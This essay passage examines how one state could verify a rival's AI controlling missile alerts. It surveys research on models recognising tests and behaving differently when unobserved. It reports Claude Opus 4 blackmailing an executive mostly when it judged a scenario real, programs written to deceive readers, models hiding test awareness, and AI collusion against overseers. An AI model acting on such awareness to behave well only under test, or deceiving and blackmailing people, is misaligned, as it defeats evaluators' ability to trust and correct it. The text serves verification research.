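These scores are well above chance but far from perfect, and we can't tell from them which row of the table above applies. A model would score 0.80 if 60 per cent of real transcripts carried an unmistakable mark and it had to guess about the rest. It could also score 0.80 from weak clues spread over all the transcripts, without ever being sure. An AI that waits for an unmistakable mark would be far more dangerous in the first case.

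Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not check. The question could also make a model more suspicious. The AUROC corrects for this only if suspicion rises equally for tests and real transcripts.

Smaller models do worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. But in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and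 colleagues examined the internal states of 15 models and found that evaluation awareness clearly increased with size. Both results may hold, since a larger model could represent the difference between simulated and real situations more clearly without using it much in its answers.

Nayan and colleagues were largely measuring whether models recognized a format. In another experiment, they rewrote test questions in casual language and ordinary requests in the style of a benchmark. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model's score fell from 0.676 on the original transcripts to 0.508. Such a model would probably be easy to fool, because A could write its scenarios to look like ordinary military messages.

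Removing the usual signs of a test might not be enough for a more capable model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. This could help A, because deciding about missile alerts is a plausible task for an AI built to manage crises. It would be less plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, however carefully A described the ships.

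A model that is told its situation is real may still classify it as a test. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told several models that they were deployed and then asked whether they were in a test or talking to a real user. The probability that a model answered "test" ranged from 15 to 55 per cent. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the probability by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. The probability was also 9 to 31 points higher for models that reasoned before answering than for versions that did not.

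The result suggests that A could not make its scenarios convincing by stating that they were real, and that its analysts' careful prose might arouse suspicion. But it doesn't show that a model would doubt a genuine crisis, because these models were correctly suspicious of prompts that researchers had written for an experiment.

### What models do when they think a situation is unreal

The best-known comparison comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one of its invented scenarios, an AI working for a company learns that an executive plans to replace it, and it also has evidence that the executive is having an affair. Anthropic added a notice asking the model to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting, and ran Claude Opus 4 500 times:

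| What the model said about its situation | Share of runs | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| It was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It did not decide | 13.8% | not reported |

If the difference in blackmail rates comes from the model's belief about whether its situation is real, the simulation greatly understates the danger. The model blackmailed in about 19 per cent of the runs where it reached a conclusion on that question. If it recognised every real situation as real, it would blackmail in 55 per cent of them.

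However, the comparison doesn't show that believing the situation was real caused the model to blackmail. Anthropic didn't assign the beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to call some runs real may also have led it to blackmail. The model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its decision. Anthropic acknowledges it can't be sure of any of its conclusions here, including its suggestion that models may assume a situation is real unless someone raises the question.

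Experimenters can avoid the problem of self-selected beliefs by varying what they tell the model. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and varied how the prompt described the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests. The rate fell to 12.2 per cent when the prompt said the situation was real, and to 13.2 per cent when it said a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average, but it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

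This suggests that "unreal" can mean two things to a model. It may behave more carefully if it thinks someone is grading it, and less carefully if it thinks its actions have no consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a similar pattern, in which models that recognise a test may try to pass it but may also comply more readily with harmful requests if real consequences seem absent. B's AI could therefore look more restrained than it is if it thinks A's simulation is a test, or more aggressive than it is if it thinks the simulation is a war game.

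Experiments that alter a model's internal states have also produced opposite results. Nayan and colleagues found that pushing Llama 3.1 8B towards treating its situation as real made it less likely to comply with harmful requests, while pushing it towards treating the situation as a test made it more likely to comply. But according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2026), a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, weakening Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of "fake or suspicious content" made it mention tests less and misbehave more.

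Baek and colleagues propose that some models misbehave in tests, even when they suspect they are being tested, because they are trying to please AI researchers with a striking result. They argue that a model hiding its aims would behave well whenever it suspected a test, though they admit this assumes that such a model would always act on its suspicions. If they are right, B's AI might escalate in A's simulation because escalation seems to fit a story about a nuclear crisis, and then hold back in a real one. A would then distrust an AI that was safe to trust, which could be dangerous too if it led A to put its own missiles on alert.

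### Evidence that recognition matters little

Some results suggest that these concerns are overstated. Cobben and colleagues checked whether awareness of being tested could explain the choices models made in their stories about prisoner's dilemmas and other games. They used a language model to search 2,666 reasoning traces from ten of the models for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. It flagged nine traces, or 0.34 per cent, and no model had a rate much above 1 per cent. These results are especially relevant to A because many of the stories concern conflicts between rivals.

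Models can also mention tests often without behaving differently. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, put 100 examples of medical advice into the prompt of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, before asking about its willingness to expand its own resources and influence. The model mentioned tests in its reasoning on 39 per cent of questions when the examples gave correct advice and on 75 per cent when they gave harmful advice. Yet its answers about resources and influence differed by less than one percentage point between the two conditions.

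Mentioning the test more often didn't change the answers in Kaplan's experiment, but every question was part of a test, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have answered real users. Kaplan also says the results don't cover a model that conceals its behaviour on purpose.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two other studies with similar findings. Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues found a difference in compliance above 1 per cent in only five of 25 models. Nayan and colleagues found that the models best at recognising tests were the least affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed, even after allowing for model size.

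Other researchers have found a larger effect. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* summarises findings by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates measured safety. The disagreement may reflect real differences between models and tests. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of awareness in only 3 of the 311 traces that Cobben and colleagues checked, but *Where we are on evaluation awareness* puts the figure at 10 to 15 per cent in audits of its behaviour.

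### Why silence is weak evidence

A might read the AI's reasoning from its 300 runs and find no mention of a test. Cobben and colleagues also relied on models' reasoning for the low rates they report, but for five of their ten models they had only summaries, which could have left out a brief mention of a test.

Even a model's complete reasoning may leave out something it has recognised. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal states of six open models with the text the models wrote. In every model, a simple statistical test on the internal states could distinguish test questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test, with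 correlations below 0.19.

An internal difference between two kinds of text could reflect their style or subject rather than a belief about being tested, so the experiment doesn't prove that the silent models had that belief. It does show that a model can carry information that separates tests from real use even when its output doesn't mention it.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, provide more direct evidence that a model can change its behaviour without mentioning a test. They studied models trained to add type hints (optional labels in computer code) more often when a situation looked like a test. They then replaced parts of the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. Use of type hints still differed between test-like and ordinary situations, by 7.0 per cent in one model and 65.3 per cent in another.

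These models had learned the habit from special training, so the figures don't show how common it is elsewhere. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* found that similar models stated nearly all of their awareness by default, but left much of it unstated when told to answer without reasoning. In a crisis with a ten-minute deadline, B might set its AI to answer at once, which would leave A with no reasoning to read.

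An AI's frequent remarks about being tested are more informative than its silence. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. A could reasonably do the same if B's AI kept remarking that the collision looked staged. If the AI never said so, A would still not know whether it had noticed. B could also have prepared the model for inspection, so A would have less reason to trust its silence than a developer would when testing its own model.

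## Ways to close the gap or to need less fidelity

A can correct some of the differences between its simulations and a real crisis, and it can make its tests harder to recognise. Where it can't do either, it may be able to change what the two sides decide in a crisis so that the remaining differences do less harm.

### Writing the scenarios together

Each side could write the part of the simulation it knows. B knows which instructions, languages and message formats its AI will receive, so it would supply templates from its command system. A knows how its own officials behave, so it would replace its invented stand-in with decisions those officials made in past exercises. This would bring the simulated context closer to the real one and remove many accidental differences in wording. It would not help with events that neither side can foresee, such as a signal officer having only a searchlight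 to signal with.

Writing the scenarios together also gives B advance notice of the test. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a similar problem with weapons that fire only after an attack, where each side would argue for firing conditions that it privately knows how to fake. B would favour scenarios in which it knows its AI behaves well. To limit this, the two sides could agree on a list of features and their possible values instead of a list of scenarios. B would then hand over its AI with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the AI's file that changes if anyone alters it, and the two sides would draw scenarios at random only after that. B could still train its AI to hold back across the whole agreed range, but this would hurt A only if the real crisis fell outside that range.

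Random drawing also lets A find out which features change the AI's choice without running all of the million or so combinations of twenty yes-or-no features. If A sets all twenty at random in each of 10,000 runs, any given combination of five features will appear about 312 times, and any combination of ten about ten times. If the AI always escalates when five particular features coincide, A will almost certainly see it happen, and can then change one feature at a time to find the cause. A trigger that needs all twenty features would have only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing. A would still miss any feature that neither side had put on the list.

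### Replaying real inputs

Recorded inputs contain details that nobody would think to invent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports how well they worked when OpenAI tested them with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers took conversations with an older model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those in real use. They did this retrospectively for three models, but for GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results.

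Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Replay was less useful when little changed. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

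The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between their replay software and the production system, and they estimate that a perfect match would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. An error of 21 times could be disastrous for A. If replay forecast one escalation in 10,000 crises, the AI might actually escalate in one of every 476, more than twice the rate A can accept.

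Replay also makes tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts in each group of conventional tests. Replay comes much closer than invented scenarios to the situation Kovařík and colleagues want, in which an AI can't tell testing from use.

An AI that acts through other software is harder to replay, because the software has to respond to what the AI does. The OpenAI researchers had a second model imitate those responses in coding sessions by the company's staff. Another language model then judged which session was real in each pair of a real session and its imitation. It wrongly chose the imitation 11.6 per cent of the time at first, and 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a matching copy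 of the code, past responses and read-only network services. This is encouraging for anyone building a replica of B's command system, although a more capable judge might still notice the difference.

B has the records that replay requires, but A doesn't. OpenAI notes in a blog post that outside researchers also lack such records, because laboratories usually can't share private conversations. When its researchers replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A could similarly use published records of old crises, but these would probably be a much poorer match.

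Even B's own records would contain many routine patrols and very few crises. The OpenAI researchers point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays. They also replayed only one reply at a time. In a replayed crisis, once B's AI acted differently from its predecessor, the other side's recorded messages would no longer make sense as responses.

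### Running the AI on secret inputs

B would not want to hand over its intelligence reports, even if they would make A's simulation more accurate. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which an American agent in the Soviet Union wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay without checking the list, but once it has seen the names it has no reason to pay. The sale could go ahead if the KGB could inspect the list and then provably forget it. People can't do this, but Schlegel and Sun suggest that an AI could if it ran on protected hardware.

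Such hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory that even the computer's operator can't read. The processor also computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs a report that outsiders can check. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends partly on how well the manufacturer built the hardware and how far one trusts the manufacturer's system for signing reports.

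*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how two parties who don't trust each other could use this hardware to test an AI. The developer sends in its model and the auditor sends in its tests, both encrypted. The hardware runs the tests and releases one overall result, with a signature that ties it to the fingerprints of the model and the tests. Later users can check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint. This strengthens the premise that B deploys the AI that A tested. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing alone can't establish this.

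The prototype ran a small, compressed model on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. At that speed, 300 runs of 2,000 tokens each would take almost four days instead of 50 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the slowdown to about five times, while Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7 per cent on recent Nvidia chips. Either slowdown would be acceptable for testing before a crisis.

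The signature proves that a particular program ran on particular inputs and produced a particular output. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this to show users that an AI's answers had passed through a safety filter. The check caught every attempt they made to alter the filter, the signed report or the answer. But one filter they used caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer could practise getting around the filter. They therefore warn against presenting the signature as proof of safety. In the strait, a valid signature would not show that B's intelligence reports were genuine, or that B's AI would receive similar reports in a crisis.

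B could reduce this uncertainty by running a protected copy during the crisis, on the same live reports that its deployed AI receives. A would ask whether the AI would leave B's missiles off alert if A left its own off alert, and the hardware would return only yes or no. The copy's context would be almost the same as the deployed AI's, including any authentication codes that A could never forge. However, the answer might be out of date ten minutes later, and B could still send the copy different reports.

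Even one-word answers can reveal B's red lines. If the AI backs down at one of 1,024 possible levels of pressure, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find which. B would therefore ration A's questions or release only an overall result, such as "no escalations in 10,000 runs". That protects the red lines, but if the AI escalates, A can't find out which feature caused it.

A and B would also have trouble agreeing on hardware. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected hardware by measuring how long operations take and which parts of memory they use. A might trust only chips made by A or its allies, while B would worry that those chips leaked. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result it trusts. But then breaking any one of the systems would leak the secrets.

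### A decision with only 120 contexts

Instead of trying to reproduce everything B's AI might see, the two governments could limit what it sees. Suppose they set up a channel for incidents at sea, and B gives its AI authority over missile alerts only in response to messages on that channel. Each message has three fields:

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| **Message type (6)** | Collision, request for an explanation, apology, warning, notice of withdrawal, lost contact |
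| **A's alert level (5)** | 1 to 5 |
| **A's force posture (4)** | In port, on patrol, following B's ships, massed |

The AI receives nothing else, so it can face only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 contexts, and A can test all of them. If A ran each context 3,000 times, or 360,000 runs in total, and the AI never escalated, A could be 95 per cent confident that the AI would escalate less than 0.1 per cent of the time in any given context. To be equally confident about all 120 at once, A would need about 7,800 runs of each without escalation. If B fixed the AI's random draws so that the same message always produced the same response, one run of each context would show how the AI would respond in all 120.

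A would have tested every context, so it would no longer need to predict which one would arise in a crisis. The AI would also be unable to tell a test from a real message, since the three fields would look the same in both. Carry-over would be nearly as secure as in a program game, as long as the deployed AI had the right fingerprint.

The AI must also have no memory of earlier messages. If it remembered the previous message, there would be 14,400 sequences to test, and if it remembered the previous five, about 3 trillion. A small summary of earlier messages would be manageable. For example, a count of earlier warnings, capped at three, would have four possible values and raise the total to 480 cases to test.

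This arrangement moves some of the uncertainty to the people around the AI. An officer has to decide whether to report a collision, and a local commander who shoots down a plane has done something that fits none of the six message types. B's government could also override the AI or stop using the channel. If it did so in one crisis out of 50 and then escalated, the real rate of escalation would be at least 2 per cent, however well the AI performed. The channel therefore does little to support the premise that the AI's choice takes effect.

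The two sides could agree that anyone leaving the channel must announce it an hour in advance. Then A wouldn't need to predict an override, as long as it could restore its own alert within the hour. B might break this rule in the most serious crisis, so A would still need to watch B's missiles.

### Programs that both sides can read

With only 120 contexts, B could replace its AI with a short program that A can read. A could then check what the program does for every input, including untested sequences. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to establish how certain programs behave towards each other. One is a proof-searching program of the kind that can cooperate with the FairBot. Two copies of it cooperate if the limit on proof length is high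 enough.

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and made cooperation more common when successful programs spread. They see this as a danger because they worry about AIs colluding against their overseers. But for rival governments, the result is a reason to disclose even part of a program.

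A model that reads a program's code can still mispredict what the program will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but the researchers got the correct answers by running the programs, and A could likewise run a program against any opponent it could specify.

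Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each copy revised its program after seeing the opponent's previous code. Copies told to deceive sometimes wrote code designed mainly to mislead a reader, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round. Later versions relied more on how the opponent had played, and a government in its first crisis would not have that history.

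The researchers then modelled what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative programs was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, programs written only to maximise their own score displaced both. The programs' ability to read each other's code therefore did not reliably favour honest ones.

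Governments may find it easier to agree on a page of plain language than on code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested nine written strategies for deciding whether to share a sum of money or take it all, depending on the other player's strategy. A language model read both players' strategies and made each decision. Sharing only with those who would share in return scored highest, and always taking scored lowest. Two other models judged the same 81 decisions and agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of them. The disagreements were over borderline cases.

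This suggests that different readers could interpret a short statement of B's policy in much the same way. But in Glass's game the model's reading of a strategy is also the decision, so a player can't write one thing and do another. B's officers could still act against the written policy, unless B also let the document control its missiles. Borderline cases would matter too, since A and B might agree on nearly every sentence and still disagree about whether moving missile crews counts as escalation.

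### Smaller steps and closer monitoring

A could also risk less on each prediction. For example, it could take one missile unit out of twenty off alert for twelve hours, instead of all of them. If B exploited this, A might lose only four times what it would gain if B did nothing, so it could accept up to a 20 per cent chance of betrayal. After 1,000 clean runs, A could then tolerate a total variation distance of almost 0.2 between the simulated and real contexts. A full stand-down requires a distance below 0.001.

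Each step also gives A a record of how the AI behaves in a real situation, which A has lacked until now. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however much its developer has tested it. A and B could find such failures while only one missile unit is at stake.

A record of small steps has the same weakness as a record of simulations, because the context changes when the stakes rise. An AI that holds back when it could gain little may still escalate when it could gain a lot. No step should therefore be so large that B would gain more from betrayal than from all the cooperation still to come. The steps also shouldn't have a known end, because expecting betrayal at the last step would remove the reason to cooperate at the one before it, and so on back to the first,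 as in nested simulations with a fixed limit.

Monitoring reduces the damage from a wrong prediction if A can respond in time. Suppose B needs two hours to prepare an attack, and A needs 20 minutes to notice the preparations and another hour to restore its alert. A would then have 40 minutes to spare. If B could attack within an hour, A would notice its mistake but couldn't restore its alert in time. Steps that A can reverse quickly are therefore worth more than steps that merely look small.

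### Commitments that change the stakes

B could also give up some of what it would gain from betrayal, so that restraint would be its better option in more of the situations that might arise. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines such commitments for a United States whose AI has given it an overwhelming advantage. In its model, an aggressive state gains *V* by using the advantage against a rival and incurs a penalty *m* if it had promised not to. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*.

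A cost that the state pays whether or not it keeps its promise, such as money already spent on a gesture of goodwill, doesn't make the promise credible in this model. An aggressive state would gladly pay it to avoid a preventive attack and then break the promise. Even a penalty for breaking the promise may not deter the state, since a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. The government's aims may also change once domination becomes possible.

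One of the paper's more promising ideas is escrow, in which a third party holds a state's valuable property and keeps it if the state breaks a promise. If the state knew when it would get the property back, it could wait until then to break the promise. The paper therefore suggests that the state keep AI chips in another country. It could use them remotely as long as it kept the promise, and the host could seize them if it didn't. B could back a promise about the strait in a similar way, provided the chips were worth more to B than anything it could gain by escalating and B couldn't take them back by force.

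Another option is to build a lock into the weapon. The lock could let a missile fire only after an enemy attack, but it would then have to detect the attack, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A lock that disables the missile outside a set area would only have to check the missile's location, which is easier. In either case, A would also have to make sure that B had no other missiles without locks. Punishment could also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant's complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The paper suggests that an attack could similarly trigger the shutdown of the attacker's military data centres, but a false alarm could then be disastrous. It presents escrow, locks and automatic shutdown as speculative.

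A commitment may not need to be fully convincing. Suppose a rival rates the harm to itself from a preventive war at 20 and from American domination at 100. It would attack if it thought the chance of domination was above 20 per cent. If it saw a 50 per cent chance that an advantage large enough for domination was possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use it, the overall chance would be 24 per cent. A commitment that lowered only the last figure to 60 per cent would reduce the overall chance to 18 per cent and remove the reason to attack.

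### How much verification is enough

The same reasoning applies to agreements in general. An agreement doesn't need perfect verification, because it only has to be better than what would happen without it. Let *H* be its value to A if B honours it, *S* its value if B betrays A, and *W* the value of having no agreement. A should accept if the chance of betrayal *d* satisfies

*d* < (*H* − *W*) / (*H* − *S*).

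Keeping missiles on alert may cause an accidental war. The earlier limit of one in 1,001 left out this risk because it set *W* at 0, with *H* at 1 and *S* at −1,000. If staying on alert has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a war in each crisis, and the war's payoff to A is also −1,000, then *W* is −10 and the limit rises to 11/1,001, or about 1.1 per cent. A could then accept eleven times as much risk of betrayal. Its simulations would still have to be very accurate, since after 1,000 clean runs the distance between simulated and real contexts could be at most about 0.008.

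Making war even worse for A hardly changes this result. If A would lose 10,000 in a war instead of 1,000, with the same 1 per cent chance of an accident, the limit is about 1.0 per cent. When a catastrophe would be far worse than anything A could gain, A should accept the agreement if betrayal is roughly less likely than the same catastrophe would be without the agreement.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how much depends on that comparison. With the loss from war set at 1,000, an agreement would have been justified at Ellsberg's lower estimate of the danger, one in 1,000, only if the chance of betrayal was below 0.2 per cent. At Kennedy's lower estimate, one in three, it would have been justified with a chance of betrayal of up to 33 per cent. The settlement included an American promise not to invade Cuba, which the Soviet Union could not verify in advance. Accepting it was reasonable if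 Soviet leaders thought war was close, but much harder to justify if they thought the danger was slight. A government can also exaggerate the danger to push its rival into a poorly verified agreement.

The argument is weaker when betrayal would be worse than the war A is trying to avoid. If standing down left A unable to retaliate, and so raised its loss from betrayal from 1,000 to 5,000, the limit would fall from 1.1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Any agreement in which a state gives up its means of defence and relies on the goodwill of a much stronger rival has this problem. The problem is smaller if A can reverse the stand-down within an hour.

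A's alternative to a full stand-down may also be a smaller agreement rather than no agreement. If taking a few missile units off alert had cut the risk of accidental war from 1 to 0.2 per cent, the limit for a full stand-down would be about 0.3 per cent. The more A can reduce the risk through small steps, the stronger the evidence it should demand before a full stand-down.
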